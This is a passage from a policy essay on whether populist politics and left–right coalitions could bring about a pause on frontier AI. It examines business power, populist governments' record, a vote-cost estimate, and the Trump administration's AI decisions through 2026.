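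Some businessmen supported leaving the European Union, including Lord Bamford of the digger maker JCB and Tim Martin of the pub chain Wetherspoons. But carmakers relied on parts and customers in the EU, and banks needed access to its markets. According to EuropeNow, business associations focused on narrower problems after the vote, such as keeping traffic moving at the ports, and did not contest Brexit itself.

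Politicians held firm largely because of the referendum. Voters had answered a single question, so a party couldn't quietly trade the result away. Leaving also became the issue on which many voters judged the Conservatives, and the UK Independence Party and later the Brexit Party were ready to take their votes if the Conservatives gave in. Those two parties applied this pressure without ever governing. A nationalist party could similarly push a larger one towards an AI pause, but it would need enough voters who cared about AI above most other things, and so far few do.

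### What companies do when populists govern

In *Business elites and populism*, the political economists Feldmann and Morgan (2022) distinguish five ways a business can respond to right-wing populists, adapting the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, voice and loyalty.

- Exit: the firm leaves the country or moves part of its business.
- Soft voice: it lobbies behind the scenes.
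- Loud voice: it opposes the populists publicly.
- Implicit loyalty: it keeps quiet.
- Explicit loyalty: it endorses them.

A firm can sometimes get results by threatening to leave a country. Poland's nationalist government backed a law that would have ended the television channel TVN in its existing form. TVN's American owner, Warner Bros Discovery, raised the possibility of leaving in order to draw the US government into the dispute, and the Polish president eventually vetoed the law.

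Businesses rarely oppose populists loudly. Feldmann and Morgan report in a EuropeNow essay that most firms choose carefully which issues to fight, or stay silent. But many German business associations oppose the nationalist Alternative for Germany, partly because they remember how business dealt with the Nazis, and Swiss firms have helped to defeat populist proposals in referendums.

Companies can criticise populists fairly safely before they take office, but have little reason to do so then, especially if the populists promise lower taxes. Once populists govern, the dangers become clearer, but the government can retaliate against critics by withdrawing their licences or using regulators against them. In Hungary, some owners received companies on favourable terms in return for political support, and could expect to lose those companies if they withdrew that support.

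*Populism, business and the transformation of network governance* (Morgan and Feldmann, 2026) argues that populist attacks on elites also weaken the networks through which companies, civil servants and experts used to settle policy quietly. This should make AI companies less confident that lobbying can stop a popular measure. But the evidence comes from case studies, so nobody yet knows how often each response works.

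If AI companies behaved like most firms in these studies, they would accept the aims of a popular pause and seek exemptions rather than oppose it openly. Exemptions could reduce Brexit's damage to a particular firm without keeping Britain in the European Union, but a generous exemption from a pause could allow the frontier training it was meant to stop.

### Have populists taken from the rich?

Funke, Schularick and Trebesch's *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023) is the largest statistical study of populists in office. They searched 770 books, chapters and articles for descriptions of almost 1,500 leaders in 60 countries since 1900. Using Mudde's definition, they counted a leader as a populist only if anti-elite rhetoric dominated both the campaign and the time in office. This gave them 51 populists, including Perón, Menem, Cárdenas, Orbán and Johnson, but not Lula.

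The list classifies leaders as populists without considering their policies, so researchers can use it to study whether leaders who attacked elites went on to take anything from them.

To estimate how each country's economy would have done without its populist, the researchers combined other countries into a "doppelgänger" whose economy had followed the same path for the previous 15 years. If Argentina had grown like a mixture of 60% of one country and 40% of another before Menem, they would compare Argentina under Menem with that mixture. After 15 years, GDP per head in the populist countries was about 10% lower than in their doppelgängers. The gap opened after two or three years and appeared under both left-wing and right-wing populists. When the researchers pretended that other countries had elected populists, the gap was a quarter to a third as large.

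The results on inequality are more directly relevant to whether populists made terms with business. Income inequality after taxes and benefits did not change noticeably, and workers' share of national income stayed about the same for around a decade. On average, then, leaders who promised to defend ordinary people against the elite did not move much income from owners to workers.

This fits the idea that populists make terms with business, but doesn't prove they do. A government may try to redistribute income and fail, or the effects of leaders with opposite policies may cancel out in an average. The data on workers' share of income also start only in 1950, too late to capture the large wage rises of Perón's first years. The main estimates cover populists who took office between 1946 and 2004, which excludes Cárdenas, Orbán and Johnson.

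Populists did more to keep their promises about foreigners. Tariffs fell less under them than in the comparison countries, trade shrank as a share of the economy, and an index of financial openness dropped by about five points. A nationalist government may therefore be more likely to keep its promises on chip exports and Chinese researchers than its promises to restrain American AI companies.

### What radical-right parties trade away

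In *The impact of Populist Radical Right Parties on socio-economic policies*, Röth, Afonso and Spies examined what nationalist parties did when they shared power with conservatives. They studied governments in 17 West European countries between 1970 and 2010. In 19 of these governments, a radical-right party either sat in the cabinet or kept it in office with its votes. They compared these 19 with other governments, giving most weight to those in similar circumstances.

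Conservatives usually wanted to cut benefits and deregulate the economy. Röth and colleagues expected nationalists to resist the cuts, because many of their voters relied on pensions and unemployment pay. They thought nationalists could more easily concede deregulation in return for stricter immigration rules, since it was technical and few voters followed it.

Governments with market-liberal programmes tended to make pensions, sick pay and unemployment pay less generous. Those with radical-right support cut these benefits less, and the longer-lasting ones among them hardly cut them at all.

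The evidence on deregulation is more mixed. On average, having a radical-right partner made no statistically significant difference to how much a government deregulated. Among longer-lasting governments, those with such a partner deregulated much less than the others, and Röth and colleagues conclude that the radical right supported deregulation only reluctantly. But there are too few long-lasting cases to support much confidence, because only five of the 19 governments they list lasted more than three years, and two of those were in Switzerland, where all the major parties share power.

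As a political issue, rules on frontier AI look more like deregulation than pensions, because they are technical and most voters would not notice if a party agreed to raise the threshold at which a pause applied. A nationalist party that wanted tighter borders could give way on AI without losing many votes, as Röth and colleagues expected such parties to do on deregulation.

The political scientist Philip Rathgeb began his research expecting radical-right parties to move left on economic policy to keep their working-class voters. In *Der Sozialpolitikeinfluss rechtspopulistischer Regierungsparteien in Europa*, a summary for the DFG, Germany's main research funder, he reports that those in office instead protected workers in established jobs and male breadwinners, usually at the expense of immigrants, the unemployed and people in insecure work. They used tariffs in some countries and family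 benefits or restrictions on migrants' welfare in others.

His later book also covers the United States. According to New Books Network's *How the Radical Right Has Changed Capitalism and Welfare in Europe*, the book argues that these policies restored inequalities of gender and ethnicity but did not address the gap between rich and poor.

Rathgeb's findings suggest that if AI threatened its voters' jobs, a nationalist government might require human drivers in lorries or make it harder to replace long-serving factory workers. Such rules would not restrict the training of AI models. Junior office workers and freelancers would probably get less help, although AI may threaten them sooner.

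### Which companies would gain from a pause?

When a populist government attacks a company, it usually has someone in mind to take over the business or benefit from its losses. Under Perón, manufacturers gained at the expense of grain exporters. Orbán's allies bought banks, and the Mexican state took over the oil industry. These beneficiaries then had a reason to defend the policy. Asking which part of capital a populist sides with is therefore more useful than asking whether he is for or against business.

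A populist who wanted to attack the AI industry could follow this pattern by taxing the leading laboratories, forcing them to sell to friendly investors, shutting out foreign competitors or putting the companies under state control. Any of these measures would give him a real victory over unpopular billionaires while leaving someone with a strong interest in building better models.

Some industries might welcome a pause. Publishers and film studios might want more time to negotiate over the use of their work, and software firms might fear that the next model will replace their products. But none of them would gain anything as valuable as a bank or an oilfield from a pause, and many also use AI to cut costs. Brexit shows that a government can keep a policy that offers big business very little, but British politicians had a referendum result to carry out and rivals ready to punish them for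 ignoring it.

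## Why do governments make terms with business, and has Trump's done so on AI?

Companies can influence a government by withholding investment, by supplying money and experts, and by getting their way on subjects that few voters follow. The AI industry has benefited from all three since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration has sided with the industry, or with some part of it, in most of its big AI decisions. But Trump never promised to restrain AI, so his record is a weaker test of whether governments accommodate business than that of a president who had campaigned for a pause. He has been willing to defy business on tariffs and immigration.

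### Why politicians worry about investment

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in market economies because everyone's jobs depend on managers' decisions. A government can forbid a company to build something, but it can't easily force one to build, so it has to offer inducements such as low taxes, subsidies or light rules.

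In the same year, the sociologist Fred Block explained why even politicians with no ties to business tend to protect it. They want to stay in office. If a policy frightens investors, they may invest less, even without lobbying or coordinating. Jobs and tax revenue then fall, and voters blame the government. Block thought politicians had more freedom during wars, when the state runs much of the economy, and during deep depressions, when investors' confidence is already low.

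Political scientists call this influence structural power. It is hard to observe because politicians may never propose a policy if they expect investors to react badly to it.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein used a mathematical model in 1988 to show that the strength of structural power depends on the policy. Suppose a shareholder can take $100 out of a company today, or leave it invested and take out $110 next year. A 50% tax on money taken out would reduce these sums to $50 and $55. Waiting would still pay 10% more, so the shareholder would have as much reason to invest as before. But if the tax were due to start next year, the choice would be between $100 now and $55 later, and the shareholder would take the money now. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that a government can redistribute a great deal without reducing investment once the right tax is in place, but that investment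 may fall while owners expect the tax.

A pause on frontier AI does badly by this standard, because it would stop one kind of investment altogether and investors would probably react as soon as they saw it coming. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, AI and chip shares fell and the Nasdaq lost more than 5%, according to Toyo Keizai's *エヌビディア､スペースX､メタ…トランプに懸けた｢AI富豪｣が支払う代償*. The new Congress had not yet met, and Trump could veto anything it passed. But share prices can fall for many reasons, and a one-day drop doesn't mean companies have cancelled any projects.

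Structural power also depends on how easily a company can move elsewhere. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has said she will keep a moratorium on new data-centre approvals until the state legislature protects residents' water and electricity bills and ends the industry's tax incentives. IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face* quotes Elon Musk's response to her victory: "Data centers in space looking pretty appealing right now." More realistically, a developer could threaten to build in Oklahoma. To escape a national pause, a company would have to leave the country, and Washington could stop it from taking its chips.

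### Experts, donors and subjects nobody follows

Companies also have things that politicians want, most obviously money. Republican committees and campaign groups received more than $600 million from technology donors for the midterms, according to Miller and Morris in the newspaper Al Bayan. Governments also need people who understand the industries they regulate, and many of those people have worked in those industries.

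Officials who used to work in the AI industry can favour it without being corrupt. They will probably know its problems better than those of its critics, and trust their former colleagues. They can also affect decisions that donors may never hear about, such as which Chinese firm gets a licence to buy chips.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan set their rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. He found that managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little reason to master it and relied on the managers' expertise, as journalists often did. Managers found it harder to get the rules they wanted on executive pay, which angered voters.

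Culpepper's argument implies that business loses influence as an issue becomes more salient, meaning that more voters notice it and let it decide their vote. Donations may even become an embarrassment. But structural power doesn't depend on voters being inattentive. A politician may fear a stock-market crash more when more voters are paying attention.

### How many votes would a pause have to win?

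Structural power works partly through elections, so the simple example calculation below, which makes five assumptions, can suggest how much a government would risk by pausing AI.

1. American GDP is $32 trillion a year.
2. Companies invest $700 billion a year in AI in the United States, which is close to what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest in 2026. Some of their spending is abroad or has little to do with AI, but other companies invest too.
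3. Half of the money buys imported equipment, mainly chips. Losing that half does not directly reduce American GDP.
4. A pause on training cuts AI investment by half, because companies keep building sites to run existing models.
5. Each 1% fall in GDP costs the governing party one percentage point of the vote. The economist Ray Fair's equation for presidential elections implies a somewhat smaller loss, about two-thirds of a point.

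The pause then removes $350 billion of investment, of which $175 billion is American output, or 0.55% of GDP. The governing party loses 0.55 points of the vote. It breaks even if the pause itself wins it about one voter in 180, net of the voters it drives away.

A fall in share prices could matter more than the lost construction. If the pause also cut the value of American shares by $10 trillion, and households spent three cents less for every dollar they lost, spending would fall by another $300 billion.

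| What the pause causes | Fall in GDP | Share of voters who must switch |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI investment stops | $175 billion | 0.55% |
| All AI investment stops | $350 billion | 1.1% |
| Half stops, and shares lose $10 trillion | $475 billion | 1.5% |
| All of it stops, and shares lose $10 trillion | $650 billion | 2.0% |

In Puck's June poll, 4% of voters named AI as their first or second issue. If a quarter of them switched to the governing party, it would gain one point, enough to break even only in the first case. In NBC's November exit poll, 23% called data centres crucial to their vote. If a tenth of them switched, the party would gain 2.3 points and come out ahead in all four cases. But voters who dislike data centres may not reward a pause on training, and people who already support the governing party can't switch to it.

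Timing would also matter a lot. Voters tend to judge a government on the economy in the year or so before an election, and in this example growth suffers mainly in the year investment falls. A president who paused AI soon after taking office might therefore lose few of these votes by the next election, provided the fall in investment didn't lead to a long recession. But the gains might fade too, because voters can't see a catastrophe that a pause has prevented.

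The economic risk to a government is therefore real but not obviously decisive. On these numbers, a pause would be clearly bad politics only if markets reacted severely or there was very little enthusiasm for it.

### What Trump's government decided

The table shows the administration's main AI decisions. The third column gives the positions of leading nationalists, who may not speak for most Republican voters.

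| Date | Decision | Nationalists wanted | Industry wanted | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Gave technology investors government posts | Less influence for Silicon Valley | Posts and lighter rules | The tech right |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China | No advanced chips for China | Nvidia wanted sales; Anthropic wanted tighter controls | Nvidia, at first |
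| December 2025 | Ordered action against state AI laws | States free to regulate | Mostly a single light national rule | Industry, in part |
| September 2026 | Signed a voluntary accord with AI companies | Executive action to slow AI | Divided between voluntary and binding rules | Companies that preferred voluntary rules |
| October 2026 | Created the Super Intelligence Force | Limits on companies, and a quarantine from China | American leadership in AI | Unclear until it reports |
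| November 2026 | Pressed Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang | Distance from technology billionaires | Investors wanted him back; the board at first did not | Huang and Nvidia's shareholders |

### How the tech right joined the government

The writer Richard Hanania seems to have coined the term "tech right" in 2023 for investors and founders such as Musk, David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley had given 70 to 80 percent of its political donations to Democrats since about 2000. Musk, Sacks and Andreessen backed Trump in 2024, and many technology chief executives attended his inauguration. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office.

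Musk and Sacks took formal roles in the administration, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, describes how a few tech-right officials at the White House and the Commerce Department came to control much of technology policy. They wrote Trump's AI Action Plan, resisted tighter limits on chip exports and arranged for American companies to build data centres in the Emirates. The tech right was already making policy when speakers at the National Conservatism Conference complained about its influence in September 2025.

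Expert advice also seems to have changed Trump's mind about breaking up Nvidia. In July 2025, he said he had wanted to do it "before I learned the facts" (Mukherjee, 2025, *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump*). His aides had told him that rivals would need years to catch up with the company. Breaking up a near-monopoly would have been a very populist policy, and he dropped the idea before acting on it. But his aides may have been right, in which case his change of mind wasn't necessarily part of a bargain with business.

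### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia had designed a weaker AI chip, the H20, to comply with American export rules. In April 2025, the Trump administration banned its sale to China anyway. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then travelled with Trump, testified to Congress and courted White House officials who favoured trade with China, according to The Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. He argued that the ban would hand the Chinese market to local rivals. The administration reversed the ban within days of Huang's meeting with Trump in the Oval Office in July.

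Officially, the administration changed course as part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. Mukherjee reports that insiders credited Huang. Both explanations involve pressure from business, though in the official one the government was also giving way to China.

In December 2025, Trump went further and let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. He said the government would take 25% of the revenue. The exchange was public, and the money was to go to the government rather than to a campaign.

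Nationalists such as Steve Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips. But the Commerce Department chose which customers could buy them, with little public attention. By 11 May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. Tencent was to get 150,000 of them and Alibaba half as many, and the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. By May no chips had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, so it has gained little from persuading Washington to allow the sales.

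The New York Times published an investigation of the approvals on 7 November, and nine days later the Commerce Department restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese developers through data centres abroad. On 19 November the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, released the licensing records. The sequence fits Culpepper's argument fairly well, though the midterms and a security scandal at Nvidia had also increased the pressure.

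### The order against state AI laws

After the Senate struck the ten-year ban on state AI laws from his budget bill, Trump tried to limit those laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March 2026) argued that Trump's order served "economic elites at the expense of populist consumer protections". This is mostly fair, but Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"* notes that the order exempted child-protection rules, which matter greatly to nationalists such as Josh Hawley. Trump thus protected the nationalist demand that burdened the industry least.

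The administration followed the order with several more attempts to weaken state laws. In March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules could override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these steps was a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argued each time that the administration had no power to override state law.

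Colorado did retreat, however. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged the state's AI Act in court, and before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Governor Jared Polis, who signed it, is a Democrat, so this concession did not depend on Republican loyalty to Trump.

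Most states didn't follow Colorado's example. States were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). In November the National Governors Association, whose AI council has leaders from both parties, warned Congress against federal overreach, according to *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (Townhall, 2026). Trump ignored many Republican governors when he issued the order, which may have gained the industry a weaker law in Colorado. But the industry did not get a reliable national exemption, which only Congress could give it.

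### A voluntary accord and a new task force

By September 2026, Bannon wanted executive action to slow AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted slower development. At the end of the month, Trump instead announced a much milder accord under which AI companies would monitor themselves. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as a voluntary agreement that amounts to self-policing.

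Administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to discuss carrying out the AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it will "aim" to have completed a compliance review by an independent board committee. The auditors might find serious problems, but none of these steps limits what a company may train.

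The accord is an unusual case of accommodation because the government asked for less than some of the companies had. Amodei later proposed a law requiring delays between models. The accord spared the companies that disliked binding rules, as well as those that said they would accept them. If Trump had mainly wanted to please the frontier companies, he could have endorsed Amodei's law, so his own dislike of regulation was probably at least as important as theirs.

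On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the government should do, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its deadline is therefore around the start of February 2027.

Clayton is a corporate lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later chaired the investment firm Apollo. The other members include Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen's venture firm, and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will also consult religious organisations and public interest groups. Nationalists will therefore get a hearing, but from people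 whose careers make them more likely to sympathise with investors. Clayton has already told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

### Trump and Nvidia's board

Nvidia's board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November 2026, amid reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value over the following days. On 17 November its chairman, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back.

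Trump and Vice President JD Vance then lobbied Nvidia's directors. Trump posted on 22 November that he hoped the board would rehire Huang, and the directors voted unanimously that day to rehire him. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* cites a Semafor report that Trump phoned into the meeting himself, but he would not confirm this. The administration also assured the directors that Huang's return would not threaten national security. The day after the vote, Nvidia's shares rose more than 31%, to $165.05, still far below their October peak of $239.24, according to Times Leader's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

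Trump's explanation sounds a lot like Block's theory. Outlook India's *'I Convinced Nvidia Board'* quotes him as saying he felt more strongly "as I saw what was happening with the company". He called Nvidia a very important part of the country. Leicht had written a year earlier that Nvidia's influence in the Oval Office rested partly on economic necessity, because so much growth depended on the company.

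The effect on voters' spending would probably have been small. On the assumptions above, a $1 trillion fall in share values would reduce spending by $30 billion, or about 0.1% of GDP, and the governing party would lose a tenth of a point. Trump may have feared a wider crash or cared about the stock market for its own sake. He and Huang are also friends. The New Republic, which is openly hostile to Trump, claims in *Trump Successfully Begs for Jensen Huang’s Return* that his personal stake in Nvidia had grown greatly.

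The episode is also evidence of the government's power over business. The directors of an enormous company had publicly ruled out rehiring Huang, but changed their minds within a week. The company needed security assurances that only the administration could give, and it still depends on the administration for export licences. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

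### When Trump defied business

Trump has overridden business most dramatically on tariffs. On 2 April 2025 he announced new tariffs on imports from nearly every country. American share prices fell by more than 10% over the next two trading days. Investors also sold government bonds, and a week after the announcement he suspended most countries' higher rates for 90 days. But he kept a 10% tariff on most imports and raised the rate on Chinese goods.

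The markets made Trump scale back his tariffs but not abandon them. Two days after the suspension, he exempted smartphones, computers and chips from the new country-by-country tariffs. So technology companies did better than most importers, even when Trump was defying business as a whole.

Technology companies lost more clearly on immigration. In September 2025, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which the companies use to hire foreign engineers. The administration soon clarified that existing visa holders would not have to pay. The fee was a victory for Bannon and other nationalists, against whom Musk had publicly defended the visas in December 2024.

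Tariffs and immigration controls are among Trump's oldest promises, and many of his voters care about them. The ban on H20 chips, which he dropped within three months, had no comparable support among voters. Populists in office have likewise kept their promises about foreigners better than their promises to take on the rich. A president who believed in a pause as firmly as Trump believes in tariffs might well impose one despite the markets, then grant exemptions when asset prices fell.

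### Does the tech right lose influence when voters care?

Leicht argued in October 2025 that the tech right's position was weaker than it looked. It could offer Trump experts, business connections, economic credibility and campaign money, but few voters. Christian conservatives and people worried about jobs can help Republicans win important states, whereas software engineers are few and concentrated around San Francisco. The tech right therefore got its way mainly on subjects that the rest of Trump's coalition didn't care much about.

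That suited crypto and, for a while, AI. But as AI became linked to jobs, children and electricity bills, the tech right came into conflict with groups that had voter support. Leicht thought the tech right had given up early on the ten-year ban on state AI laws, once public attention made defeat likely. He predicted that by 2028 the tech billionaires could become a burden to Republicans, exposing the party to attacks from Democrats or to an anti-AI challenger in its own primaries.

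He thought Nvidia's influence was partly economic, so growing public concern should damage the tech right's advisers and donors much more than it damages Nvidia.

Republicans' reactions since the midterms support the first half of that prediction. By June, the activist Amy Kremer, who helped organise Trump's rally of 6 January 2021, was already a prominent conservative opponent of his technology allies, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). After the defeat, Miller and Morris report, she accused Republicans of gambling on AI money and ignoring their voters. The strategist Brendan Steinhauser wanted the party to distance itself from Musk, Huang and Sacks. Some technology leaders were planning what the Washington Post called a "dramatic shift in strategy". Palantir and Meta had hired lobbyists with closer ties to Democrats even before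 the vote.

Republican leaders in Congress have also moved towards restrictions, at least on chips. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese customers from using them remotely. Congress may therefore restrict Nvidia's exports even though the company is important to the economy and had won the president's support on the issue.

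Trump himself has hardly changed his position. On 19 November, before talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said people should be careful with AI but that the United States opposed "any form of strict regulation", Excélsior reports in Spanish. Three days later he helped Huang get his job back. The December meeting added deadlines to the accord but did not make it legally binding. Leicht's argument has so far applied better to members of Congress, most of whom want to be re-elected, than to Trump, whom the Constitution bars from running again.

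In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht also anticipated that Republicans would find it hard to turn against AI. He compared a governing party that attacks AI to one that campaigns against inflation while prices are rising. In both cases, voters would ask why the party hadn't acted already. He thought Republicans might instead present AI as a trade, in which young professionals in Democratic cities lost office jobs while blue-collar workers gained jobs building data centres. The midterms make that look less promising. Democrats defeated Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio, two centres of the building boom, partly by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

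His forecast of the campaign was less accurate. In *how ai becomes a political crisis*, a ChinaTalk interview from a few months before the vote, he said he wouldn't be surprised if AI still got fairly little attention in the midterms. He expected the results to make politicians of both parties feel obliged to act in 2027, which may still happen.

High salience may hurt the tech right more than it helps a pause. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that public anger is good at stopping laws but bad at producing precise ones, because politicians attach AI to whatever they were already campaigning about. He thinks a popular movement for a pause is doomed, and that careful safety rules are more likely to come from compromises made away from public attention. But Culpepper found that business is strongest in quiet negotiations. Leicht partly accepts this, since he wants the threat of populism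 to push companies into compromising early.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes experiments in several countries in which researchers showed people competing political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation. The arguments changed which policies people preferred, but made them less willing to take political action and less likely to support extreme petitions. If that holds outside experiments, a campaign could also make voters more favourable to a pause but less willing to act to get one. The American midterms seem to show the opposite, perhaps because a proposed data centre gives people something nearby to oppose.

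The next Republican nominee will have to worry about these voters in a way that Trump does not. Leicht considers Vance, who rose partly through the National Conservatism Conference, the likely nominee. Yet less than three weeks after the midterms, Vance was helping to persuade Nvidia's directors to take Huang back. According to a source quoted in Times Leader, the White House chose Vance for this partly because he had worked in Silicon Valley.

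## Have coalitions of political opponents ever stopped a technology?

Coalitions of political opponents have stopped technologies, though mostly one project at a time. Left and right together cancelled the American supersonic airliner and a West German nuclear plant. A freeze on nuclear weapons and a ban on human cloning had wide public support, but neither became American law. Controls on ozone-destroying chemicals stopped a whole class of products, with help from the largest manufacturer. These cases help in judging a current dispute over whether people who fear an AI catastrophe should join left-wing and right-wing populists to get a pause.

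### The case against a left–right alliance

*Press Play To Continue* (Leicht 2026) argues that even people mainly worried about catastrophe should oppose a pause. Leicht accepts that left and right can stop a bill together, as they did when they saved state AI laws in 2025. But a pause requires writing a bill and passing it, and he argues that such mixed coalitions rarely win 60 votes in the U.S. Senate. Earlier proposals shared by Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, such as a cap on credit-card interest, have had little success in Congress.

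He expects moderates to distance themselves from a proposal that both fringes support. A senator with his own AI bill could easily show that he isn't against technology by condemning the pause. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked Sanders's data-centre moratorium within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First".

Leicht worries even more about what would happen if the coalition won. People who fear for their jobs or their electricity bills have bigger lobbies than people who fear extinction, so sponsors who had to compromise would drop the safety provisions first. "You'll get a pause, but perhaps not the export ban," he writes. A treaty also takes years to negotiate, while a politician about to run for president wants a victory before the primaries, so he would take the domestic moratorium and promise the treaty for later.

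Leicht thinks a pause in the United States alone would be worse than none, because chips, money and researchers would eventually gather in another country. He sees the current position as favorable ("I like our hand") because a few private companies lead, they need enormous sites that governments can see, and democracies control most of the supply chain.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht warned that popular movements find it hard to change their demands because supporters see a change as betrayal, but AI policy has to change as the technology does. One of his examples was a legal threshold of about 10^25 training operations, which he thought was already unworkable. A year later, Sanders and Greg Casar put the same number in their bill to pause advanced AI, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026).

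The threshold of 10^25 operations is outdated. If each of the 100,000 chips at the site that trained GPT-6 Astra did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site would pass that threshold in about three days, and training Astra took at least four months. The pause would therefore cover many models far behind the frontier, which is a problem for anyone who wants to stop only the most dangerous systems, but not for someone who wants to stop nearly everything.

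### Why campaigners want one anyway

Alex McCoy, who works with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks Congress will legislate on AI whatever safety advocates do. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says that if the movement stays out of politics, "its concerns will be left out". Safety advocates have little power alone. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, and in a 2025 poll the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. The risk that an ally might drop a safety clause from a bill matters less if advocates could get neither the clause nor the bill without that ally.

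John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants campaigners to approach parents worried about chatbots and people who live near data centres. "We need an ocean to connect the islands," he says. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that striking Hollywood writers, towns fighting a data centre and researchers who write about the singularity have little in common.

Maxime Fournes, of the campaign group PauseAI, argues that one simple demand holds a movement together. He values the pause partly as a way to build a large constituency that understands catastrophic risk and would support other good policies too. This partly answers Leicht's point about changing demands. Leicht's counterexample is the campaign to leave the European Union, which united many kinds of people behind a single goal but then couldn't move them on to another.

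*contra leicht on ai pauses*, a LessWrong post responding to Leicht, argues against the fear of a one-sided pause. It predicts that the national security establishment would oppose one, and that the president would then veto it or negotiate an international pause instead. Leicht answered in the comments that this scenario requires a movement strong enough to get a pause through Congress but too weak to stop officials from delaying it for years while they negotiate. He is right that this is a narrow range. The post similarly criticizes him for imagining safety advocates with "precisely enough power to mess things up."

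The reply is more persuasive about Leicht's alternative, which is to begin with transparency rules, then build up independent auditing, then write narrow laws to fix whatever the auditors find. His plan doesn't cover what to do if they find that a model is too dangerous to build on and that only a worldwide halt would help. People who already believe this have no reason to wait for the audit.

Events since March 2026 support both sides. Leicht wrote that there was no moderate version of the pause for a radical campaign to help, but by the autumn there were at least two: Dario Amodei's pacing proposal and the AI Kill Switch Act. Yet Amodei rejected a pause in the same essay that set out his plan for a law, which is very much how Leicht expected moderates to use the idea of a pause. The break-in at Hugging Face probably did more than any protest to produce both proposals.

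A commenter also pointed out that Sanders's moratorium bill already contained an export ban, so the left had not dropped that provision from its first draft. But Leicht's prediction was about what would survive bargaining, and nobody has bargained over the bill yet. The House turned to AI in September with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which deals with electricity bills and which WKAR describes as a nod to voters' anxiety.

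### An airliner and a reactor

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the government to helping build a supersonic airliner. Boeing won the contract for the airframe, and taxpayers were eventually to pay 90% of the cost of the prototypes. Environmentalists feared sonic booms, noise around airports and damage to the upper atmosphere. Fiscal conservatives and Senator William Proxmire, a Democrat known for attacking government waste, thought the aviation industry should pay for its own aircraft. Economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith also opposed the subsidy.

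Richard Nixon, Boeing and the leaders of the AFL-CIO supported the plane. They warned that without it, Americans would lose jobs and Britain, France and the Soviet Union would take the market.

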